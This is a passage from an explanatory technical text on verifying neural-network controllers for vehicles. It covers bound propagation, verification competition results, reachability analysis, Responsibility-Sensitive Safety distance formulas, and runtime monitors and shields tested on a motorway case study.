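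The requirement still holds. Both neurons output their sums unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 because it subtracts the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. These two values cannot occur together, since h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.6.

A verifier that uses linear bounds keeps a formula in x₁ and x₂ for each neuron. In this example x₁ cancels out and the verifier finds the exact range. Usually it has to approximate, because ReLU bends at zero and no single linear formula matches it on both sides of the bend. Suppose x₁ may range from 0.2 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. Then z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Linear relaxation encloses the bent curve between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, so ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.25. It follows that

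y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0. For these wider ranges, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.2, and the true minimum is still 0.2. The linear relaxation bound of 0 is halfway between these values, which is too low to confirm that y is at least 0.1.

### Splitting into cases

The verifier can close the rest of the gap by treating the two sides of the bend separately. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If it is zero or negative, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every input.

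A branch-and-bound verifier first calculates a quick bound on the network's outputs for the whole set of inputs. If that bound is too loose to prove the requirement, the verifier splits the set in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts shown to meet the requirement and splits the others again. It stops when no parts are left, which proves the requirement, or when it finds an input that breaks it.

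A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the original example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0.5 is enough even for interval arithmetic. In the lower half, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.4, and in the upper half the limits are 0.6 and 0.5, so y is at least 0.1 in both. In general the bound is 0.2 minus the width of the slice, so getting within 0.01 of the true minimum takes 20 slices. Twenty slices for each of five inputs would make 3.2 million boxes. Splitting every input this way is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks mostly split on neurons.

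If the requirement were y ≥ 0.3, the network would break it for every input with x₂ below 0.15. These inputs would form a counterexample region, a set of inputs for which a verifier has shown that the network breaks the requirement. A counterexample region is more useful to engineers than a single failed test because they can retrain the network on the whole region or keep the vehicle out of it.

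A sound verification method never declares an unsafe system safe. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are both sound, but when they fail to confirm a requirement, the network may violate it or the bound may be too loose. A complete method always determines whether the requirement holds, given enough time and memory. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because the number of neurons is finite. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard optimisation finds its exact minimum.

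Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. According to Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a given set produces an output in a given set is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities describe both sets. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof, mostly in how it represented real numbers. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network once, but every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

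### What verifiers can solve

Katz and co-authors proved this result in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier that extended a standard solver for linear inequalities to handle ReLU. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

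VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had eleven teams and 30 sets. The table gives the best result on some of the 2026 sets.

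| Problem set | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice suits the positions and speeds | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Steering stays close to a linear formula | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 59 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
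| CIFAR-100 | Same, for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | Same, for road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

The contest's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make them as tight as possible. It solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the contest.

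A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property set for it, some of which let only a single pixel vary. It failed on 22 of 60 problems for much smaller image classifiers in another set, though the organisers had chosen those 60 partly because the same tool had failed on them before. The number of neurons with an undecided sign matters more. The organisers also included networks that a program had rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

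The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for road vehicles. The most accurate of these networks classified 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound. To catch faulty tools, some of the 2026 problems had known answers or counterexamples that the designers had hidden. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main part, incurred 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN incurred one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on a small vision transformer, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's result deserves caution because the designers had removed most problems with a counterexample, so a false proof would rarely be detected, and because ACT incurred ten penalties elsewhere. Ladner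 and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check. A safety case could then rely on a small checking program instead of a large verifier.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and applying interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on y of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which just meets the requirement. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.5 − 0.4 comes out as 0.09999999999999998, which is less than the stored value of 0.1, so a verifier would fail to confirm the requirement. This error is harmless, but rounding the other way could lead a verifier to confirm a requirement that does not hold. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

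The network in the vehicle also rounds its calculations, and may round them differently from the verifier. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different processors use different orders. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's inputs must now meet the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the output conditions by up to 10⁻⁴, it still earns full points but no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

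Verification tools can still disagree. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, while two other tools refuted 17 each. Both of those tools must therefore have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the three lost points, so the disagreement was probably over a case on the very edge of the requirement.

Engineers can allow for small rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter requirement, such as y ≥ 0.11 instead of 0.1, and showing separately that rounding cannot change y by more than 0.01. Larger differences arise when developers compress a network to fit a vehicle's processor. Storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits spaces the possible values about 0.008 apart. In the two-neuron example, an error of that size in one weight changes y by at most about 0.007, but a large network has millions of such errors,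 so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the compressed one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists tools made for compressed networks, such as QEBVerif, and general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, that researchers have also applied to neural networks.

### Why local robustness is not safety

Most of the competition's image problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in an ordinary image may go up or down by one step. For a small photograph with 3,072 values, one proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Testing could never cover that many images, but they all look the same to a person.

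Even this limited property is hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained specifically to make their robustness provable. One classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but a verifier could also prove robustness to changes of two steps for only 66.0 per cent of all test images. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

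A robust network can also be wrong. A detector that reports "no obstacle" for every image is perfectly robust. A proof about a correctly classified photograph of a pedestrian is more useful, but it covers only near-copies of that photograph. If the pedestrian steps to the left or changes coats, many pixels change by far more than ε. One set of competition problems involves camera movement instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The best tools solved 99 per cent of them, but the movements are tiny, for instance 0.01 mm along the camera's axis in either direction. At that size, covering one metre of travel in a single unchanging scene would take 50,000 proofs.

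The competition problems closest to pedestrian detection use a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The task is to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. The best tool proved this for 66 of 72 problems. However, the images measure 52 by 52 pixels, so if one covered the 60-degree view of the camera described earlier, an adult 79 m away would be about one pixel high.

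The main obstacle is specifying what to prove, and larger and faster verifiers would not remove it. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, someone has to give the verifier a formula for the set of all images that show one. This would require a pixel-level definition of a person, and developers needed a neural network because they had no such definition.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by letting a second network define the images. In one set of competition problems, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks the generator and a distance estimator together, as one network with five inputs. The property now has a physical meaning, which is that the estimated distance is close to the true one. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems. But the proof covers only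 pictures that the generator can produce. Engineers still have to test whether these include every view that a real camera will record, and that testing has all the usual difficulties.

Proofs are most useful for networks whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. An engineer can write a requirement such as "if the distance is below the stopping distance, the brake command is at least 0.9", and a verifier can check it for all distances and speeds at once. The proof assumes that the measured distance is right.

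### When the command changes the next input

A brake command changes the car's speed, which changes the next input to the network, so proving that each command is reasonable does not prove that the car stops in time. Reachability analysis follows this feedback loop from a set of possible states, such as all distances between 97 and 97.5 m and all speeds between 25.2 and 25.5 m/s. It calculates every command the network might issue in these states, then every state the car could be in one time step later, and repeats the process. If none of the sets contains a collision, the car is safe for that number of steps.

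Errors in the bounds build up from step to step. Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 m to the right of its lane's centre, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its offset. After one step the true offset is between 0 and 0.5 m. A tool that uses plain intervals subtracts a correction between 0 and 0.5 m from an offset between 0 and 1 m and gets a range from −0.5 to 1 m, because it ignores the fact that large corrections go with large offsets. The calculated range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it is 58 m wide, although the car is within 1 mm of the centre.

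*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) avoids this by using star sets. A star set describes states as x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and linear inequalities limit the α's. The commands use the same α's as the states. In the lane example, the offset is 0.5 + 0.5α and the correction is 0.25 + 0.25α, with α between −1 and 1. Subtracting the correction from the offset gives 0.25 + 0.25α, which is exactly the true range from 0 to 0.5 m. Where a neuron's sign is undecided, the tool splits the star in two.

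The method was applied to an emergency braking system. Its controller, a network with two inputs (distance and speed) and hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, had learned to brake by trial and error in a driving simulator. A second network converted brake force into deceleration. With intervals or ordinary polyhedra, the calculated sets became useless after two steps of 1/15 second, but star sets stayed tight for 50 steps. The exact calculation took 831 seconds. A faster version, which encloses all the stars in a single box after each step, took 104 seconds and gave almost the same limits.

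The researchers then searched for the highest initial speed at which they could prove the system safe, meaning that at every step the car still has time to stop by braking fully. This speed was 26 m/s (94 km/h) with the obstacle 90 to 100 m away, 15 m/s at 50 to 60 m, and 4 m/s at 10 to 20 m. The proof covers only 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds, whereas the car took 8.5 seconds to stop in one simulated run from about 26 m/s. It therefore does not show that the controller completes the stop.

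The result also depends on the model of the car. The simulated car stops in v²/25 metres, a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², so it needs 27 m to stop from 26 m/s. At 7 m/s², a more realistic value for a dry road, it would need 48 m. A correct proof based on an optimistic model can therefore lead to the approval of a speed that is too high for a real car.

### A racing car with a laser scanner

The braking controller received distance and speed as two ready-made numbers. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tried a harder problem, in which the network works directly on sensor data. Their small racing car drives along a corridor with right-angled bends. Its only sensor is a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with up to 1,081 laser rays, and a network turns these distances into a steering angle. They tried to verify that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range, stays at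 least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one bend.

The researchers trained networks with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. With 21 rays, the tool Verisig verified ten of twelve controllers. With 41 rays, it verified 98 of 100 slices of the starting range for one smaller network, and the researchers stopped the runs on the other two after 24 hours. It did not finish for the larger network with 41 rays or for either network with 61. Even successful proofs were slow. Verifying one of the larger 21-ray controllers took an average of more than six hours for each of 40 slices, or over ten days of computing in total.

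The tool spent only about 10 per cent of this time on the network and most of it on the model of the car and the corridor. When the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. These branches multiply with the number of rays, so a faster network verifier alone would not make a full scan feasible.

The researchers also ran the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, ten times each in the unmodified corridor and ten times each with most of its reflective surfaces covered. The car avoided the walls in 72 of 120 runs in the unmodified corridor and in 109 of 120 with the surfaces covered. A ray that strikes a shiny surface at an angle may not return, and the scanner then reports open space where there is a wall. The proofs were correct for a sensor model without such reflections, but that model did not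 fit the unmodified corridor. One verified controller crashed there in all ten runs, while one that Verisig had failed to verify crashed in only two.

### Current results for closed loops

Closed-loop tools have their own yearly comparison, ARCH-COMP, which does not rank tools in its category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools took part, with 12 control problems. One problem, which Tran and colleagues had also used, is an adaptive cruise control scenario. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. In 2019 the star-set method needed about 51 minutes in total for a network of this size, with the starting range cut into ten parts. In 2026 the tool CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that the distance stays safe, though on a different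 computer.

The 12 problems, with their variants, gave CORA 23 tasks. It proved 14, refuted seven and left two open. One proof, for a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, took 33 seconds. Another, for a cart that balances a pole, succeeded only after the CORA team shrank the starting set to 40 per cent of its size in each of four dimensions, or less than 3 per cent of its volume. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set grew until it was useless.

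Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For a robot that has to drive round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Developers who plan for verification from the start can therefore prove more. However, the controllers in all 12 problems are small, and they work on physical quantities such as position and speed, not on camera images.

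### What no algorithm can decide

These proofs cover a fixed number of steps. A stronger proof would show that a vehicle never reaches a dangerous state, however long it runs. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide this for every neural control system. The result holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, when the system starts from one known state and the controlled system only returns each command as the next input.

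The proof builds a simple computer out of the network. The computer has two counters and a numbered list of instructions, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The network's three inputs are the current line number p and the two counters. A few neurons test whether the computer is on line k by calculating t = max(0, p − k + 1) and a = max(0, t − 2·max(0, t − 1)), which is 1 if p equals k and 0 for any other whole number. The value a switches on the neurons that carry out instruction k. Each pass through the network performs one instruction, so running the network in a loop runs the program. The system reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops, and mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they stop.

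Despite the theorem, Schilling and Zimmermann show that an algorithm can check any given number of steps exactly for systems whose movement follows linear formulas, with a fixed set of rules for switching between them. Their examples include adaptive cruise control. A search that adds one step at a time will eventually find a dangerous state if one is reachable, but it may run for ever if none is. For a train that has to stop within a minute, engineers may need only a proof about a fixed number of steps.

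The theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular controller is safe for ever. One way is to find a set of safe states that the vehicle cannot leave in a single step. A vehicle that starts in the set then never leaves it. The verifier has to check only one step, but it must do so for every state in the set. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, in which a second network, called a safety certificate, describes the set. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates and refuting six. A vehicle can also check such a certificate while driving.

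These control tasks have only two to six state variables, and finding a suitable set becomes harder as the number grows. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) instead uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to derive the set from the physics of driving and then prove that the network's commands respect it.

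## Proving limits for safe driving commands

A safety envelope is the set of commands proved, under stated assumptions, to keep a vehicle safe given its current state. When one car follows another, a command is inside the envelope if the following car can carry it out until its next chance to react and still stop behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as the engineers assume it can. This condition depends on the cars' positions, speeds and braking rates, not on how the controller chose the command. Engineers can therefore prove an envelope once and apply it to any controller, including a neural network that nobody can inspect.

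### The following-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known envelope for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that absolute safety cannot be guaranteed, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a collision if the cars around it steer into it, and only a parked car avoids such situations. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, which is how they interpret the legal duty of care.

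Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into formulas. The rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and avoiding an accident whenever possible without causing another. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS sets conditions that someone can check, more than it prescribes how to drive, and that there is a mathematical proof that a car meeting these conditions avoids collisions.

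The rule against hitting a car from behind requires a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max.

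Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes fully just as the rear car is accelerating. The rear car covers 15.25 m before it reacts, reaching 31 m/s, and needs another 120.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the gap between them must be at least about 79 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. The gap was just long enough for the worst case when it fell to d, so the cars cannot collide during this response. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too short. When several cars are nearby,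 the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

### Who chooses the assumptions

The safe distance depends heavily on values that someone has to choose. If engineers can rely on a deceleration of only 3 m/s² instead of 4, d rises from about 79 m to about 119 m. At 30 m/s, that is a four-second gap, double the common two-second rule. If each car is 5 m long, a lane would carry about 870 cars an hour at this spacing, compared with about 1,280 at 79 m. Other drivers would also probably keep moving into the gaps.

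Less cautious values lead to crashes when they are wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 11 m earlier, and the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h. Setting b_max to infinity would remove this risk, but each car would then have to assume that the one ahead could stop instantly, and d would be about 135 m. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 5 m to d. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends the model to driving functions that run outside the car, where any delay also increases d.

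Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should settle these values, because they define what one driver may assume about another. The values could differ between human drivers and driverless cars, and between dry and icy roads. So far, standards cover only part of this, and developers still have to choose the values and justify them. In IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard amended in 2025, the engineering association IEEE defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider. On its web page, *WG*, the IEEE working group responsible for the standard describes a companion document with approaches for finding suitable values, and warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

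The choice can also affect who is blamed for a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility in simulated conflicts by replacing the tested car's response with that of a reference driver. The researchers use three reference models, including RSS, to see whether the result depends on the model.

### Ice, hills and other objections

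In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, which came from a project that Intel supported, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the formula for common situations. Their main objection is that a car rarely knows the right values to put into it. For example, a 10 per cent downhill gradient takes about 1 m/s² off a car's braking. If the car ahead has already reached level ground, this alone raises the safe gap in the example from 79 to 119 m. Cornering uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking, and brakes fade when they overheat. The car ahead may have unusually good brakes, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it.

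Assuming the worst for every value would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps of more than 600 m for two cars at 25 m/s, with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface. With good grip for both, about 40 m is enough. They propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, such as "flat dry motorway" or "icy hill", and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which part it is in. They admit that this may seem only to move the uncertainty, but argue that it becomes easier to handle. Near freezing point, for instance, a car can switch to the distance for icy roads before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. However, recognising the conditions is a perception task, and developers may well give it to another learned component.

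*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes another way to be less cautious, which is to start with limits on the unknown quantities and tighten them using observations made while the system runs. In the paper's example, a car could start with a gap of 119 m and shorten it to 79 m once it had enough evidence that its brakes achieve 4 m/s².

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s², both at 30 m/s. The formula gives d = 0 because the car needs 37 m less than the lorry to stop. But the lorry starts to slow half a second before the car reacts, and the gap shrinks by almost 2 m before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed. A car only 1 m behind would therefore hit the lorry. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the rear car brakes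 less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover the other case.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye stated its rules as equations of motion and not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, have since written the following-distance rule in a formal logic and proved with a theorem prover that it prevents collisions. Such a proof does not address the objection in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) that, under RSS, a driver can be held responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when doing so helped other road users. Mobileye defends its approach as planning for reasonable worst cases, much as human drivers do, and invites outsiders to find a scenario that RSS cannot handle.

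### A proof for journeys of any length

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer worked on a case study from ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. In the case study, a neural network must drive a simulated car on a motorway without hitting other cars.

The model has two cars in a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment and at any rate within its limits. The controlled car chooses a new acceleration at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals, and its brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least b_min. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed. The constants are symbols, so the proof holds for any values that satisfy a few conditions, such as b_min being no greater than b_max.

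The researchers wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A program in this logic can pick any value that meets a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat itself any number of times. The motorway program picks an acceleration for the other car and one for the controlled car from its envelope, and both cars then move for at most T seconds before the cycle starts again. The theorem is that if the cars start in a safe state, they never collide, however often the cycle repeats.

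The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle. The invariant is essentially that if both cars braked now, the controlled car at b_min and the other at b_max, the controlled car would stop without touching the other. KeYmaera X checks every step against the rules of the logic. The main proof for a car driving behind another had about 21,000 steps and ran in about 15 seconds. A second proof covers the case where the other car is behind and the controlled car has to accelerate away in time.

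### From the proof to a check on each command

The proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, but it does not show whether a particular network stays inside it. ModelPlex, a method for deriving runtime checks, turns the envelope into a formula that a computer can evaluate with ordinary arithmetic. The formula takes the current state and the proposed command, and is true only if the safety proof covers that command in that state.

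The network in the case study gives a score to each of three commands, which are to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The car carries out the command with the highest score. Braking always passes the check. To hold its speed (a = 0) or accelerate, the car must be able to do so for T seconds and still stop in time at b_min. Compared with braking at once, this takes an extra distance of

(1 + a/b_min)·(v·T + ½·a·T²),

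where v is the car's speed. If a is the highest possible acceleration, the required gap equals the RSS distance. RSS always allows for that acceleration during the response time, while this check uses the acceleration the network has asked for. With the values from the earlier example and T = 0.5 s, the limits are roughly:

| Gap to the car ahead | Commands that keep the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Over 79 m | Brake, hold speed or accelerate |
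| 71 to 79 m | Brake or hold speed |
| 56 to 71 m | Brake |
| Under 56 m | None |

Engineers can use the check for monitoring, shielding or verification. A monitor replaces the network's command with braking whenever the check fails. VeriPhy generates code for such monitors, along with a proof that the code is correct. A shield checks all the commands and picks the highest-scoring one that passes. If accelerating scores highest at a gap of 75 m but fails the check, a monitor makes the car brake, whereas a shield may let it hold its speed.

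Verification applies the check before the car drives. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for this called VerSAILLE. A network verifier searches the states that satisfy the invariant for one in which the network chooses a command that fails the check. If no such state exists, the safety proof covers the network, and the car needs no monitor.

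Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The tool NCubeV therefore splits the problem into simpler ones with linear conditions, passes them to an ordinary verifier, and uses exact methods where the approximation is inconclusive. On a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues proved networks safe in some scenarios and listed every counterexample region in others.

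### The first network

The first motorway network failed verification. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions, where the network's command fails the check. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from sample inputs in these regions and found 538 crashes when the car ahead drove as it normally does in the simulator, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. A failed check does not always lead to a crash, because the car ahead may keep going or the network may brake at its next decision. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in normal traffic.

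The researchers then started 1,000 runs in states where braking could still prevent a collision. The car ahead made an emergency stop, and the controlled car could brake only at b_min. The car crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs when the network controlled it alone. With a monitor or a shield, it never crashed, and its average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of its time steps, and the monitored car never did. The absence of crashes is only a test result, because the monitor was a Python version without VeriPhy's guarantees about the generated code.

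The network performed badly because of how it was trained. The simulator controls other cars with a model designed for studying congestion, and these cars rarely brake hard. The network also always had full braking power in training, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, tested a check based on the RSS formula on the same case study. The controllers supplied with the case study crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the check and in one of 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved controllers that were rewarded during training for crashing. The ordinary controllers crashed in only 10 of 200 runs without the check.

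The strictest version of this check required at least the gap that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one. It prevented crashes, but a safety envelope does not ensure that a car makes progress. In 100 seconds on a single lane, the ordinary controller drove only about 80 m with the check, compared with 970 m without it. Once no car was in view, the check became inactive and the controller itself slowed the car to a stop.

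### No crashes in tests, thousands from counterexamples

For a second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common in training. In each control round, a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting one, and 80 per cent of training runs began in states where a crash was avoidable. They also assumed constant braking of 5 m/s². The new network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. But when NCubeV checked the network for traffic of two to five cars, the tool found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

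Both results can be true because the tests only sampled possible situations, while the verifier searched every combination of positions and speeds that met its conditions, including any that the simulator almost never produces. The test runs started in randomly chosen states and then reached only the states that the network's driving led to. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a crash give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs end in one.

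The 8,713 crashes also do not measure how often the network would crash on a road, because the researchers deliberately started those simulations in dangerous states. The number of regions does not measure danger well either, since a verifier may divide one large dangerous area into many small regions. But real traffic may produce some of these dangerous states more often than the simulator does, so a developer could not dismiss them as too rare to matter.

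Neither network passed, so the study supports using monitoring and shielding, and using verification to find faults, but it does not include a motorway-driving network proved safe. The second network also had only two layers of 16 neurons. The researchers chose this size because the time needed to list all counterexample regions grows exponentially with the size of the network. A monitor evaluates only the command, so its running time does not depend on the network's size.

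### When the simulator contradicts the specification

The case study's written specification did not match its simulator. According to the specification, the brake command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, the command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate program adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The safety proof therefore did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, and Prebet and colleagues had to train their own with a different setting.

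The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. A shield normally intervenes only while the traffic behaves as the model describes, because the proof applies only then. Here, that condition would have switched the shield off in most situations, so the researchers relaxed it. They assumed throughout that the specification was right and the simulator wrong, but they concede that this is not always so and that another project might need a different model.

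Some crashes came from the simulator's arithmetic. In 181 simulations with normal traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the controlled car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator calculates motion with Euler's method, which in its simplest form treats speed as constant within each time step. This slightly overestimates how far a braking car travels. A car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in 90 m, but with ten steps a second the calculated distance is 91.5 m, so the car appears to hit a stationary vehicle 91 m away. With 100 steps a second, the calculated distance is 90.15 m and the car stops in time. When the researchers used finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own commands remained.

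### Positions and speeds the car may not know

All these proofs assume that the car has accurate positions and speeds. A larger gap can allow for small errors. If the sensors may overestimate the gap by up to 2 m and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s, adding about 6 m to the 79 m in the example covers both. But Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some probability of a series of wildly wrong readings, so no margin is completely certain to be enough.

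A margin does not help with a false negative, because if the perception software misses the car ahead, there is no gap to check and nothing stops the controller from accelerating. Missing information contributed to the one crash that Bombarda and colleagues recorded with their check active. The simulator reported only the four closest vehicles ahead, and while these were in other lanes, the controller received no data about a car in its own lane. That car appeared in the data only after the controlled car had overtaken one of the four. The controlled car was making one decision a second and reacted too late, but it had no crashes in 100 runs when it made two decisions a second.

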